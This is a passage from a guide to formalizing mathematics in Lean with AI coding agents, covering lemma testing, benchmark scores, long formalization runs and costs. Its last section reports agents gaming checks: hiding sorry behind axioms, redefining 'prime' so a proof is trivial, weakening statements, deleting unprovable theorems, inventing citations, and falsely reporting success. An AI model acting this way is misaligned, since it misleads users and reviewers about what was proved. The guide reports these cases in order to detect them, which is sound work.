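- The first needed a bound on how many more balls it takes to cover a set when their radius is halved. No such bound follows from the set being "totally bounded", as the lemma assumed. Take k points, each at distance 1 from all the others. One ball of radius 1.2 covers them all, but with radius 0.6 it takes k balls, and k can be as large as one likes.
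- The second said that one of two things must hold, but for certain values of the parameters neither did.
- The third used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. This works if the curve only falls and the rectangle takes its height from the left end. For the rising line y = x between 0 and 1, that rectangle has height 0, while the area is 1/2.

The agent never proved any of them. It kept returning `sorry` and proposed larger and larger rewrites of the surrounding code, but did not suggest that the statements might be false. A human discovered that they were false by constructing counterexamples, and the third one above shows how little work this can take. Zhang, Lee and Liu now recommend that a person review every statement before the agent tries to prove it, look for counterexamples to any inequality that isn't obvious, and recheck the statement if the agent keeps returning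 `sorry`.

### How to test a lemma

Suppose a plan contains the lemma that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≤ 2 log n for every whole number n ≥ 1, where log is the natural logarithm. The sum grows about as fast as log n, so the lemma is true for large n and looks safe.

The first case to try is the smallest. For n = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the lemma reduces to 1 ≤ 0, which is false. LeanMarathon reports a false lemma that failed in the same way, because its hypotheses allowed a logarithm on the right-hand side to be zero. Other cases worth trying are two equal values where the author probably imagined different ones, and the extreme values that the hypotheses allow.

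A short program can then test many more cases:

```python
from math import log

total = 0
for n in range(1, 100001):
    total += 1 / n
    if total > 2 * log(n):
        print(n, total, 2 * log(n))
```

It prints only n = 1 and n = 2. A program that instead tried 1,000 random numbers up to a million would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding either failure. Rounding can also produce a false counterexample when the two sides are nearly equal, so any counterexample a program finds needs an exact check.

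Lean can supply that check, as in the modulo-6 example, if the agent proves the negation of the lemma:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n →
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, 1 / ((k : ℝ) + 1) ≤ 2 * Real.log n := by
  intro h
  have bad := h 1 le_rfl
  norm_num at bad
```

Here k runs from 0 to n − 1, so the terms are 1/(k + 1). The proof applies the lemma to n = 1, and `norm_num` reduces the result to 1 ≤ 0, a contradiction. The negation means only that the lemma fails for some n. An agent could not prove that it fails for every n, because the lemma holds for all n ≥ 3.

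Trying to prove the negation also helps when no program can check all the cases, as with a claim about all curves. The agent then has to construct a counterexample, like the line y = x above. If it finds none, the lemma may still be false.

Finally, a second agent can try to refute the lemma. It should start in a fresh session with the statement and its definitions but not the plan, because the plan's argument might persuade it that the lemma is true. It should be asked for a counterexample rather than a general review. Separate reviewers also caught false lemmas in the Fermat's Last Theorem run described below. False counterexamples do little harm, since Lean can check any that the agent proposes. This makes the agent safer to rely on than an AI judge that approves proofs.

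The obvious fix for the example is to require n ≥ 3, but the agent must first check where the plan uses the lemma, because a later proof may need n = 1. It should also check that the lemma is strong enough for its purpose. In one LeanMarathon run, a trivial object satisfied a lemma's conclusion, so the lemma was true but useless.

### A pipeline that looks for counterexamples

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, built much of this testing into an automatic pipeline. They used Claude Code and Codex to translate a logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. Before other proofs build on a statement, agents test it by trying to prove its negation or to find an object that satisfies a definition but shouldn't. If they succeed, the pipeline repairs the statement and redoes the proofs that depend on it. It also checks that the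 repair hasn't narrowed the textbook's claim, since adding a hypothesis is an easy way to get rid of a counterexample.

When an agent works on a `sorry`, it reports one of three results. PROVED means the proof compiles, PARTIAL means some goals remain, and FALSE means the agent has evidence against the statement. If the search stalls, for example because several agents report FALSE, the pipeline tries to prove the negation. If a counterexample succeeds, the pipeline stops all further attempts and sends the statement for comparison with the textbook. If the theorem is merely difficult, the pipeline splits it into smaller tasks with at most three `sorry`s each.

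One error got past these checks. A rule of logic allows one to go from a claim about an arbitrary y to a claim about everything, if y does not appear in the assumptions. The textbook gives this condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without it, one could go from "if y is even, then y is even" to "if y is even, then every number is even". Lean accepted the faulty rule because definitions in Lean can describe bad rules as well as good ones. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the rules and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition.

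Agents that inherit a false statement tend to work around it, adding more unfaithful statements that depend on the first. Fixing this can mean discarding the whole chain of statements. Even with the automatic checks, the project took about six person-months of expert work, and the experts rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems.

### Reading a stuck proof

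A failed attempt by GPT-5.4 in *MathAdv* shows two harmless ways to get stuck. The problem concerns an element x of a group in which x¹⁵ = 1. The order of x is the smallest positive power that gives 1. Near the end, the proof had facts named `horder_dvd`, which says that the order divides 3, and `horder_ne_one`, which says that it isn't 1. It needed to conclude that the order is 3. That is obvious in prose, because 3 is prime, but the model chose a tactic that cannot do it. This line can:

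```lean
exact ((Nat.dvd_prime Nat.prime_three).mp horder_dvd).resolve_left
  horder_ne_one
```

Earlier in the same attempt, the model needed x³ = 1 but had derived only x² = 1. The goal is still true, but proving it takes another small argument: x¹⁵ = x · (x²)⁷ = x, so x itself is 1. The proof needed this argument as an extra lemma, which changing tactics would not have supplied.

If an agent tries to prove the false lemma about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n by induction, it first has to prove the n = 1 case in Lean, which is 1 ≤ 0.

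| Likely problem | Signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tactic | The goal passes every test and follows from the displayed facts in a line or two of prose | Search Mathlib, or write the step out in full |
| Missing lemma | The goal passes every test, but the prose argument takes several steps or uses a fact that isn't on display | State the missing fact as a lemma, test it and add it to the plan |
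| False statement | A special case gives an absurd goal; the prose argument works only with an extra assumption; several attempts stall at the same point | Stop proving and look for a counterexample |

The tests should come first because they cost a few cents, while a long proof search can cost many dollars. Large rewrites are only a weak sign of a real problem, since agents also abandon good proofs when they see a lot of errors. They are a stronger sign when the same `sorry` remains after each rewrite.

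When an agent finds a false goal, it must test the lemma the goal came from, because a bad proof step can produce a false goal from a true lemma. For example, an agent trying to prove 2 ≤ 5 might set out to show that 2 ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ 5. In LeanMarathon, the first proof route for a claim about the eta function led to a false inequality, although the claim was true. If the lemma passes the test, the agent should keep it and go back to the step before the goal became false. If the lemma fails, the agent has to correct the plan and recheck every proof that uses it.

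## Searching for the Lean proof: what gets proved and where it stalls

A lemma that has passed its tests still needs a Lean proof. Many goals can be proved in one line, but agents tend to stall on goals that need hundreds of lines of definitions and smaller lemmas that Mathlib doesn't contain.

### How an agent closes a goal

Suppose the agent has to show that 2xy ≤ x² + y² for all real numbers x and y:

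```lean
import Mathlib

example (x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

It can try several commands in place of the `sorry` and compare the results:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `ring` | Fails, because it proves only equations |
| `linarith` | Fails, because it treats x², y² and xy as unrelated quantities |
| `exact?` | Searches Mathlib and finds the lemma `two_mul_le_add_sq` |
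| `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]` | Succeeds, using the hint that (x − y)² is never negative |

It makes sense to search the library early, because the agent then needs no idea of its own. If Mathlib has no suitable lemma, the agent has to supply the idea and leave the algebra to a tactic. Take the version with three variables, xy + yz + zx ≤ x² + y² + z². Twice the difference between the two sides is (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)², which the agent can work out in prose and pass on as hints:

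```lean
example (x y z : ℝ) :
    x * y + y * z + z * x ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 + z ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y), sq_nonneg (y - z), sq_nonneg (z - x)]
```

Automation achieves much less without an agent to supply ideas. In early tests on proofs about programs, Sosso and colleagues got the best results from agents based on Claude Code, with Aristotle slightly behind. Automated provers without a language model did far worse, as expected of tools designed to fill small gaps between steps. Kimina-Prover, a model trained for Lean, proved only 7 of 32 tasks in one set and 34 of 183 in another.

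A longer proof may take the agent dozens of passes through the working cycle described earlier. The Lean tools described in *AXLE* (2026) help by turning each open goal into a separate lemma, which the agent can compile without the rest of the proof, and by merging the finished pieces.

### AutoformBench

The best evidence on what agents can prove comes from AutoformBench, a set of 341 tasks that Arnal and colleagues published in November 2026. They chose theorems just beyond what Mathlib covers from 24 advanced sources, mostly lecture notes, in fields from probability to algebraic geometry. For each task, the agent gets the theorem in Lean, the definitions needed to state it, and the source's prose proof. The agent has to supply every missing Lean proof, of which there is one in 230 of the tasks and between 2 and 59 in the others.

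Experts with at least PhD-level training, hired through Labelbox, wrote the Lean statements. Another expert reviewed each one, as did Arnal's team with help from frontier models. At least one audited statement corrects an error in its source, which omitted two factors of 1/2 from a formula for the smallest value of a function F on sets. For example, if a set V has one element, and F is 0 on the empty set and −1 on V, the smallest value is −1, but the printed formula gives −2.

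Nine models worked on the tasks in the same simple agent loop, which let them edit files, search Mathlib and run Lean. Each model had one scored run per task, with a $200 spending limit. If a model reported failure before spending 10% of that, the loop normally told it to keep working. The last column gives the score each model would have had if the loop had let it stop.

| Model | Tasks solved, out of 341 | Share | Solved if allowed to stop early |
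|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% | 150 |

These scores depend heavily on the loop. Of the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 in the loop but only 6 when it had to answer once, without running Lean. Price doesn't predict the scores well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matched Claude Fable 5, and the 341 DeepSeek runs cost only about $4,000 in total.

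Task difficulty is largely consistent across the nine models. All nine solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved any of another 59. Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model did, and missed only one that another model solved.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model can build the missing definitions and lemmas. The field still makes some difference. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, while Astra solved 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves and no other model solved more than 7. But the models showed little sign of specializing, since a model that did better overall usually did better in most subjects.

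The main evidence that missing definitions and lemmas make tasks hard comes from Astra's 281 solutions. About 93% of them use extra lemmas and 73% use new definitions. In a typical solution, the final proof depends on 300 lines of Lean, including 24 supporting definitions and lemmas. Across all the solutions, this supporting material makes up 94% of the code. The longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer other models solved it. That correlation alone would be weak evidence, since hard theorems tend to have long proofs for many reasons, but most of the length here comes from building what Mathlib lacks. A user can therefore learn a lot about a task's difficulty by first checking which of the needed definitions Mathlib already has.

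### Why runs stop

In AutoformBench, the model gave up before using up the agent's budget in 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs. The budget ran out in the other 42.

Some models do much better when told to continue. After this instruction, Astra solved 12 of 13 tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 41 of 199, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of 134. So it is worth telling a model to continue at least once, but a user who sees no progress after that should probably change the model or the plan.

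Arnal and colleagues tested whether Claude Code's own loop made a difference by running Opus 5 both in Claude Code and in their common loop, with the same tasks, Lean tools and budget. Claude Code solved 218 tasks and the common loop solved 211. Both solved 198, Claude Code alone solved 20, and the common loop alone solved 13. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 13 would still come up about 30% of the time, so the results don't establish that Claude Code is better.

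In 18 of the 20 tasks that only Claude Code solved, both versions followed the same mathematical plan, but the common loop stopped with one or two proofs still missing. In those cases Claude Code's finished proofs added a median of 1,402 lines, while the common loop's unfinished ones added 415. On Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where curves or surfaces meet, the common loop searched Mathlib 55 times, wrote 442 lines and left the central part unproved. Claude Code searched 38 times and wrote 1,740 lines, including the missing theory.

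Claude Code was also cheaper on all 20 tasks, with a median cost of $56 against $120. The comparison somewhat favours Claude Code, because the common loop failed on all of these tasks and failed runs tend to be long. The common loop kept searching Mathlib for a lemma it needed to write itself, and the costs show that it didn't stop for lack of money.

In long runs, failed attempts and error messages also fill up the agent's context, the text it can take into account at once. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system built on Claude Code that limits this by giving each part of the work to a subagent. The main session receives the results but not all the failed attempts. AutoformBench's loop instead has the model summarise the conversation when the context is nearly full, and keeps the Lean files as they are. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 101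 of its 180 tasks only after at least one such summary, while Astra never needed one for a task it solved.

Running the same model again helps little. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times on 72 of the tasks. Each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them, and its three runs together solved only one more task than its best single run. More reasoning per step can help more, depending on the model, though neither approach can prove a false lemma. When they lowered the reasoning setting, Sol's score on the full set fell from 201 to 114, but Claude Fable 5's stayed at 181.

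### Nine Erdős problems and 44 conjectures about sequences

The theorems in AutoformBench have known proofs, whereas with an open problem the agent also has to find the argument. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 353 Erdős problems then stated in the Formal Conjectures collection. It solved nine, including two questions that had been open for 56 years, though two of the nine were variants of the listed problems.

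The agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. Gemini had written the Lean statements, so the agent first had to prove that each definition produced the right first few terms. It proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers found to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

Problem 125 is a good example of how the search works. It concerns the sums of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The problem is to determine whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large N. The answer is no.

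In one of the agent's sketches, a single lemma contained almost all the difficulty. The agent passed it to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised prover, which failed to prove it. The agent then separated out two facts: some powers of 3 nearly equal powers of 4, and the sums leave gaps at the scale of those powers. AlphaProof proved both facts, and then the lemma itself.

The agent's subagents could call AlphaProof on single goals, and they shared a collection of partial proofs, which other models ranked by how promising they looked. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared it with a basic agent that only wrote Lean, compiled it and tried again, leaving notes in the file for its next session. The basic agent also solved all nine Erdős problems. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138, but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others.

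The comparison covered only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show how many of the 353 the basic agent would have solved by itself, or whether those would have included any that the full system missed. The underlying model clearly mattered, since neither the basic agent with smaller Gemini models nor AlphaProof alone solved any of the nine.

Each success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the 344 failures. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the nine solutions would have cost about $11,800 each. The paper doesn't give the actual total.

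Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the best partial proofs for a sample of the unsolved problems. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result from the literature, but no such result existed. Both failures would be easy to miss in a prose proof, where a reader might mistake the restated theorem for a simpler problem or believe the invented citation, but in Lean the `sorry` still marks the unproved step.

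This also reduces the time experts spend on failed attempts. In the earlier audit of prose answers to Erdős problems, experts had to grade 200 proofs, most of them wrong. Here they had to read only the statements that came with a finished proof and check that each one matched what Erdős meant.

The success rate of 9 in 353 is already out of date. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by October 2026 OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of open problems. It's still useful to know that the agent's successes came mostly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts. Letting the agent disprove a conjecture also helps. Adamczewski and Bloom count a proof of the negation as a solution in their benchmark, so a false conjecture doesn't have to end in a failed search.

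### From a project manager to a two-day run

In 2025, coding agents needed constant direction. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a researcher at Galois, a software verification company, used Claude Code to formalize a paper on concurrent programs that the researcher had co-written in 2009. Claude Code planned the whole formalization, and the researcher acted as "project manager", telling it which stage to work on next. About halfway through the plan, it had produced 2,535 lines of Lean.

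Most steps needed at least one round of correction. The agent fairly often got stuck on an error and kept trying similar fixes, especially after a change to a basic definition that the rest of the code relied on. In the worst mistakes, which were rare, the agent misunderstood a concept without causing an error in Lean, wrote the misunderstanding into the comments, and later relied on those comments. Undoing these mistakes took so long that the researcher thought the project had probably been slower than doing the work by hand.

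People and agents can also divide the work more clearly. One project set out to prove in Lean that System Capless, a programming-language design, is sound. People supplied the definitions, theorems and proof strategies, and ordinary coding agents wrote the proofs. The agents completed 87% of 189 tasks, and people had to step in on 16%. The code came to more than 14,000 lines.

The runs became much longer during 2026. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, reports that Josef Urban formalized much of a topology textbook in the proof assistant Megalodon. Urban used a single long-running agent, which wrote about 130,000 lines in around two weeks. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes formalizing a textbook in Lean with hundreds of agents at once.

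By October, the mathematician Scott Armstrong considered autoformalization easy. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) lists several research results that Armstrong and collaborators had formalized in the previous two or three weeks. The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits where solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down, took about 48 hours. A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours.

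Armstrong's method takes little typing but a fair amount of setup. The user puts several papers with different proofs of the theorem into a folder and installs Armstrong's publicly available instructions for the agents. A main agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, has another agent find the easiest proof to formalize and a third write it up as a plan. The main agent then maps which statements depend on which. The important statements are written in Lean first, and the agents may not change them afterwards.

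Up to 12 subagents write the proofs. Most run on GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model that gets about 80% of its work right, and stronger models repair the rest. Armstrong advises running the agents on a server with many processors, because they compile Lean in parallel and even one or two large projects can slow the machine down.

The computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel tried something similar with less computing power and no knowledge of the subject. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (2026), he describes asking Claude to use the proof assistant Isabelle to formalize the main theorem of a financial mathematics paper about when an investor can be sure of beating the market. Claude finished the proof after three weeks of nearly continuous work, in over 100,000 lines.

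When the stronger model, Claude Fable 5, reached the usage limit on Traytel's subscription, Claude Opus 5 took over from its notes and plans. Traytel contributed a one-sentence request, many encouragements to keep going, and occasional suggestions to look in Isabelle's public archive of proofs before formalizing a new concept. The main theorem's statement is complicated, and Traytel admits to being "quite clueless" about the field, so someone else has to judge whether the statement is faithful.

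| Project | Time | Lines | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a paper on concurrent programs (Galois, 2025) | Probably longer than by hand | 2,535 | Direction at each stage |
| Plasma theorem (Ilin, March 2026) | 10 days | 10,445 | 229 prompts |
| Financial mathematics, in Isabelle (Traytel, summer 2026) | 3 weeks | Over 100,000 | Short request, encouragement, occasional hints |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem (Armstrong, autumn 2026) | About 48 hours | 414,000 | Source papers, instructions, choice of agents |
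| Paper by Armstrong and Vicol (Armstrong, autumn 2026) | About 36 hours | 270,000 | Much the same |

The trend is real, but these projects differ too much to compare exactly. Armstrong is an expert on the theorems, ran a dozen agents at once, and pays for several subscriptions to both Claude and ChatGPT. A beginner with one subscription should expect a time closer to Traytel's three weeks.

### What a formalization costs

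The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of how much work it took or how hard the theorem is. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, gives an extreme case. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, came out on 20 November 2026 at 17.5 million lines. Five days later there was a readable version of about 478,000 lines, which Anthropic had produced with Claude. The first version was more than 30 times as long, though both prove the same theorem. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, and may well shrink too.

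Line counts sometimes agree. Zhang and colleagues note that LeanMarathon and another system, Gauss, each needed about 4,000 lines for Erdős Problem 1196. But agents can write a thousand lines in minutes, so their proofs may run long unless someone asks for short ones.

Cost is a better measure, if it includes failed runs. In AutoformBench, successful runs cost $28 each on average, but failed runs took up 62% of the $125,606 total, and including them raises the cost to $74 per solved task. These are averages over nine models at public prices, and a user can spend much less per solved task by picking a cheap model or stopping hopeless runs early.

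Easier problems cost less. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues gave Theo 32 randomly chosen problems from past Putnam competitions, already stated in Lean, and it proved all of them for about $5 each. Theo also formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, though in five of the seven it accepted some results from earlier papers as axioms instead of proving them. This is a reasonable way to check a paper's own argument and can save a great deal of money, but the theorem then depends on those earlier results being correct.

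### When to start in Lean at once

For a known theorem with a settled Lean statement, a prose proof may help less than one would expect. Arnal and colleagues ran Opus 5 on all 341 tasks with and without the source text. It solved 204 with the text and 200 without. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with the text and 133 without. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the text didn't save time or money. The models can probably reconstruct the proofs of these known theorems without it.

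The book's text did matter for particular theorems. With it, Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem, a way of counting the zeros of a function inside a loop, by following the book's steps. Without it, the model built the tools for counting zeros but never connected them to the theorem. In another task, the model followed the book's argument and got stuck on two technical steps that it couldn't complete in Lean. When it didn't have the book, it found a different argument that was easier to formalize. So an agent that is stuck on a published proof should be free to look for another one.

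These results don't carry over to new mathematics. Even on Putnam problems, Numina-Lean-Agent did much better with its prose prover than without it. The unsolved Erdős problems also show that an agent can easily keep writing Lean code around a gap it can't fill.

Theo decides separately for each goal whether to try proving it directly or first have a prose proof written and criticised. The decision depends on the length of the Lean statement, how complicated its logic is, and how much space the source gives to the step. For example, Theo tries a direct proof if the step is described as immediate in the source, but starts with a prose proof if the step takes up a whole section. The critic asks specific questions about the prose proof, for instance about an unstated assumption or an appeal to a "standard argument", instead of passing or failing it. The prose prover then has to answer them.

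Suppose a direct attempt to prove a lemma in Lean costs $2, while writing a careful prose plan and then proving the lemma costs $10. If the direct attempt works with probability p, trying it first costs 2 + (1 − p) × 10 dollars on average, which is less than $10 whenever p is above 20%. Most lemmas in a good plan are fairly easy, so it is usually cheaper to try them directly in Lean first, with a small budget, and to write more prose only for those where that attempt fails.

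The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting harm, which is true of a failed proof, since the agent can delete it, but not of a bad definition. In the Galois project, a theorem turned out to be false, and the agent had to replace one of its basic types and rewrite several definitions and proofs, which took two attempts. Definitions that many lemmas will use therefore deserve careful thought in prose, even when they take only a few lines of Lean.

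The agent should also go back to prose when the only `sorry` left in its Lean file stands in for the proof of a statement nearly the same as the theorem. The file can look almost complete at that point, but the agent hasn't yet found the proof.

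## Catching shortcuts and checking the finished proof

When a coding agent reports that it has proved a theorem, the proof may still contain a gap, or the theorem may no longer be the one the user asked for. This happens often enough that every such report should be checked. Programs can do most of the checking, but finding some failures requires a person to read the code.

### How a run can end in apparent success

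Suppose a user asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, in the form that for every n there is a prime larger than n. The agent gets stuck and leaves this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  sorry

theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime :=
  larger_prime n
```

The theorem `infinitely_many_primes` contains no `sorry`, and Lean gives no warning about it. But it only repeats `larger_prime`, which has no proof. Lean does warn about `larger_prime`, but that warning disappears if the agent declares `larger_prime` as an axiom instead.

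An agent can also change a definition. Schoolbooks say that a prime is divisible only by 1 and itself. Without the word "only", the proof takes one line:

```lean
def IsPrimeNumber (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 ∣ p ∧ p ∣ p        -- divisible by 1 and by itself

theorem infinitely_many (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ IsPrimeNumber p :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n, one_dvd _, dvd_refl _⟩
```

Every whole number fits this definition, so the proof can use n + 1. The file has no `sorry` and no added axiom, and the theorem looks like the intended one.

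The agent may weaken the statement it was asked to prove, for instance by adding the hypothesis n < 100. Sometimes it stops with errors still in the file and reports that the proof is complete.

### How often this happens

Published rates of shortcuts come from very different settings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites Paglieri and colleagues' case study of a research swarm, a large group of agents working together, in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks (48%) passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

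In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran a small prover model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on Putnam problems and counted a proof as successful if it compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`. When they listed the axioms of every compiled proof, they found that 19 proofs in the worst setting depended on `sorryAx`, out of 44 by Gusev and Bernal Neira's count. The same model was already known to exploit a bug in an old version of Lean that let a search tactic leave a gap without flagging it.

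The share is so high partly because the model could prove so few of the problems. It produced 25 real proofs and 19 false ones. On an easier set with 400 real proofs, 19 false ones would have made up less than 5%.

An audit of easier problems found far fewer shortcuts. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) checked 635 published proofs of competition problems by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained a `sorry`, but eleven relied on compiled code that the kernel does not check. The developers may have removed bad proofs before publishing, so these counts don't show how often the models write them. A third prover's "released proofs" were just the original problems with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

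In Lwin's tests on software verification, Claude Code with Opus 5 at low effort solved 99 of 100 tasks by the benchmark's rules, but only 87 of the proofs used nothing beyond the three standard axioms. Lwin explains that a proof can inherit extra axioms from lemmas already in the project, so the other 12 are not evidence of cheating. However, a task can count as solved on the benchmark even when its proof depends on extra axioms.

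False reports of success are common outside Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test by Su and colleagues, who ran ten models in Claude Code on complete scientific workflows. Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Such reports are easier to avoid in Lean, because the agent can compile the file before reporting.

An agent can still misreport its changes after the proof compiles. *OPAL* (2026) describes coding agents that had to improve existing Lean libraries according to a metric. One theorem relied on small numerical lemmas with kernel-checked proofs. One of these lemmas stated that 30 / log 2 rounds down to 43. In two runs, the agent switched the theorem to versions of the same lemmas proved with `native_decide`. This tactic runs a compiled program and adds the answer as an axiom, so the theorem gained eight axioms. In one of the final reports,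 the agent still claimed that the change "introduces no sorry/axioms".

### Cheating or a mistake

Some of this conduct looks deliberate. In a forum discussion from June 2025, *Claude 4 agent in VS Code* (vanhulle, 2025), the Lean user Eric Vergo reported that Claude Code had deleted theorems it couldn't prove, which lowered the number of `sorry`s. He said it had also added axioms despite explicit instructions not to. Ignorance of Lean doesn't explain this well, although an agent can lose track of an instruction in a long session.

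More systematic evidence comes from machine learning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in its tasks and asked AI judges whether each submitted solution exploited one. The judges said yes in 57.1% of their decisions. Reminding the agents that the result had to be valid didn't reliably help, so a prompt line such as "do not add axioms" is worth including, but the proof still has to be checked.

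Other cases look more like mistakes. The 2025 discussion began with a complaint that Claude often stopped early and declared everything fixed. Dressler replied that an agent in that editor saw only part of Lean's output, so it may have reported success because it couldn't see the errors. Willem vanhulle thought too little training on Lean was also a more likely explanation for Vergo's examples than cheating.

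The false report in *OPAL* could be a mistake of the same kind. Using `native_decide` doesn't require writing the word `axiom`, so an agent that searched its own changes for that word would have found nothing.

In Vamshi and Yang's experiment, the model didn't need to intend to take shortcuts during the run. It never saw Lean's error messages. It wrote many attempts, and the software kept whichever ones compiled, whether or not they were real proofs. The model may have learned to write false proofs in training, but a filter that accepts them will collect them from any model that occasionally writes one.

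A user can rarely tell from a file which explanation is right, and doesn't need to know in order to reject the proof. The distinction matters more for choosing the checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This strict classification is useful because checks designed to catch deliberate deception will also catch careless mistakes.

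*OPAL* found that better measuring tools did not make the agents' results more likely to pass verification. The agents improved the numbers they could see, but without a contract specifying what had to stay unchanged, they damaged other things at about the same rate. So the user should settle the statement, the definitions and the permitted axioms before the run starts.

### Does the statement match?

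In his post on the Xena blog, Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about any Lean project, particularly one written by AI. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem as stated in ordinary language. Answering it requires reading the statement and its definitions, as described earlier.

A surprising number of projects fail at this point without any trickery. About 290 of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and Buzzard counts around 38 of these in which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything, but a reader who sees a paper next to a folder of Lean code could easily assume it did.

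Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes using Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its website, which is written by a language model. The proofs were fine, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. An agent had to compare the sentences with the code to find them.

Comparing the theorem's text before and after the run isn't enough. In Mathlib, `IsGreatest S a` means that a belongs to the set S and that nothing in S is larger. Lwin points out that if an agent redefines `IsGreatest` to mean only that a belongs to S, the theorem's text stays the same but its claim is much weaker.

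### Does it compile on another machine?

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. The agent will usually say it does, but it may have edited the file after the last successful run, or its copy may depend on something missing from the version it handed over. So the user should start from a clean copy of the project, run `lake build` and read the warnings as well as the errors.

This should happen in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program can't reach the rest of the computer. Lean tactics are programs that can do anything when they run, including deleting files. The Lean Language Reference warns that once malicious code has compromised the system, no later check on that machine can be trusted. A large project may also need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, as Buzzard found with the Fermat proof.

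A proof can also stop compiling under a newer release of Lean. This happened to two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files, although nobody had changed them. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which release to use. Both files were easy to repair and their theorems were still true, but a reader following the instructions would have seen errors. The agent should record the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib with the proof.

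Checks made at different times also need to cover the same version of the file. Lwin's system computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It accepts a proof only if the file that passed the check, the file a reviewer approved and the file on disk all have the same digest.

### Does it prove the theorem, and from which axioms?

The next question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A successful build doesn't settle this, as the example with `larger_prime` shows. This command does more:

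```lean
#print axioms infinitely_many_primes
```

For that file, the list would include `sorryAx`. If the agent had declared `larger_prime` as an axiom, that name would appear. If the proof used `native_decide`, recent versions of Lean would list a separate axiom for each computation. However, the list would show no sign of the false definition of primes.

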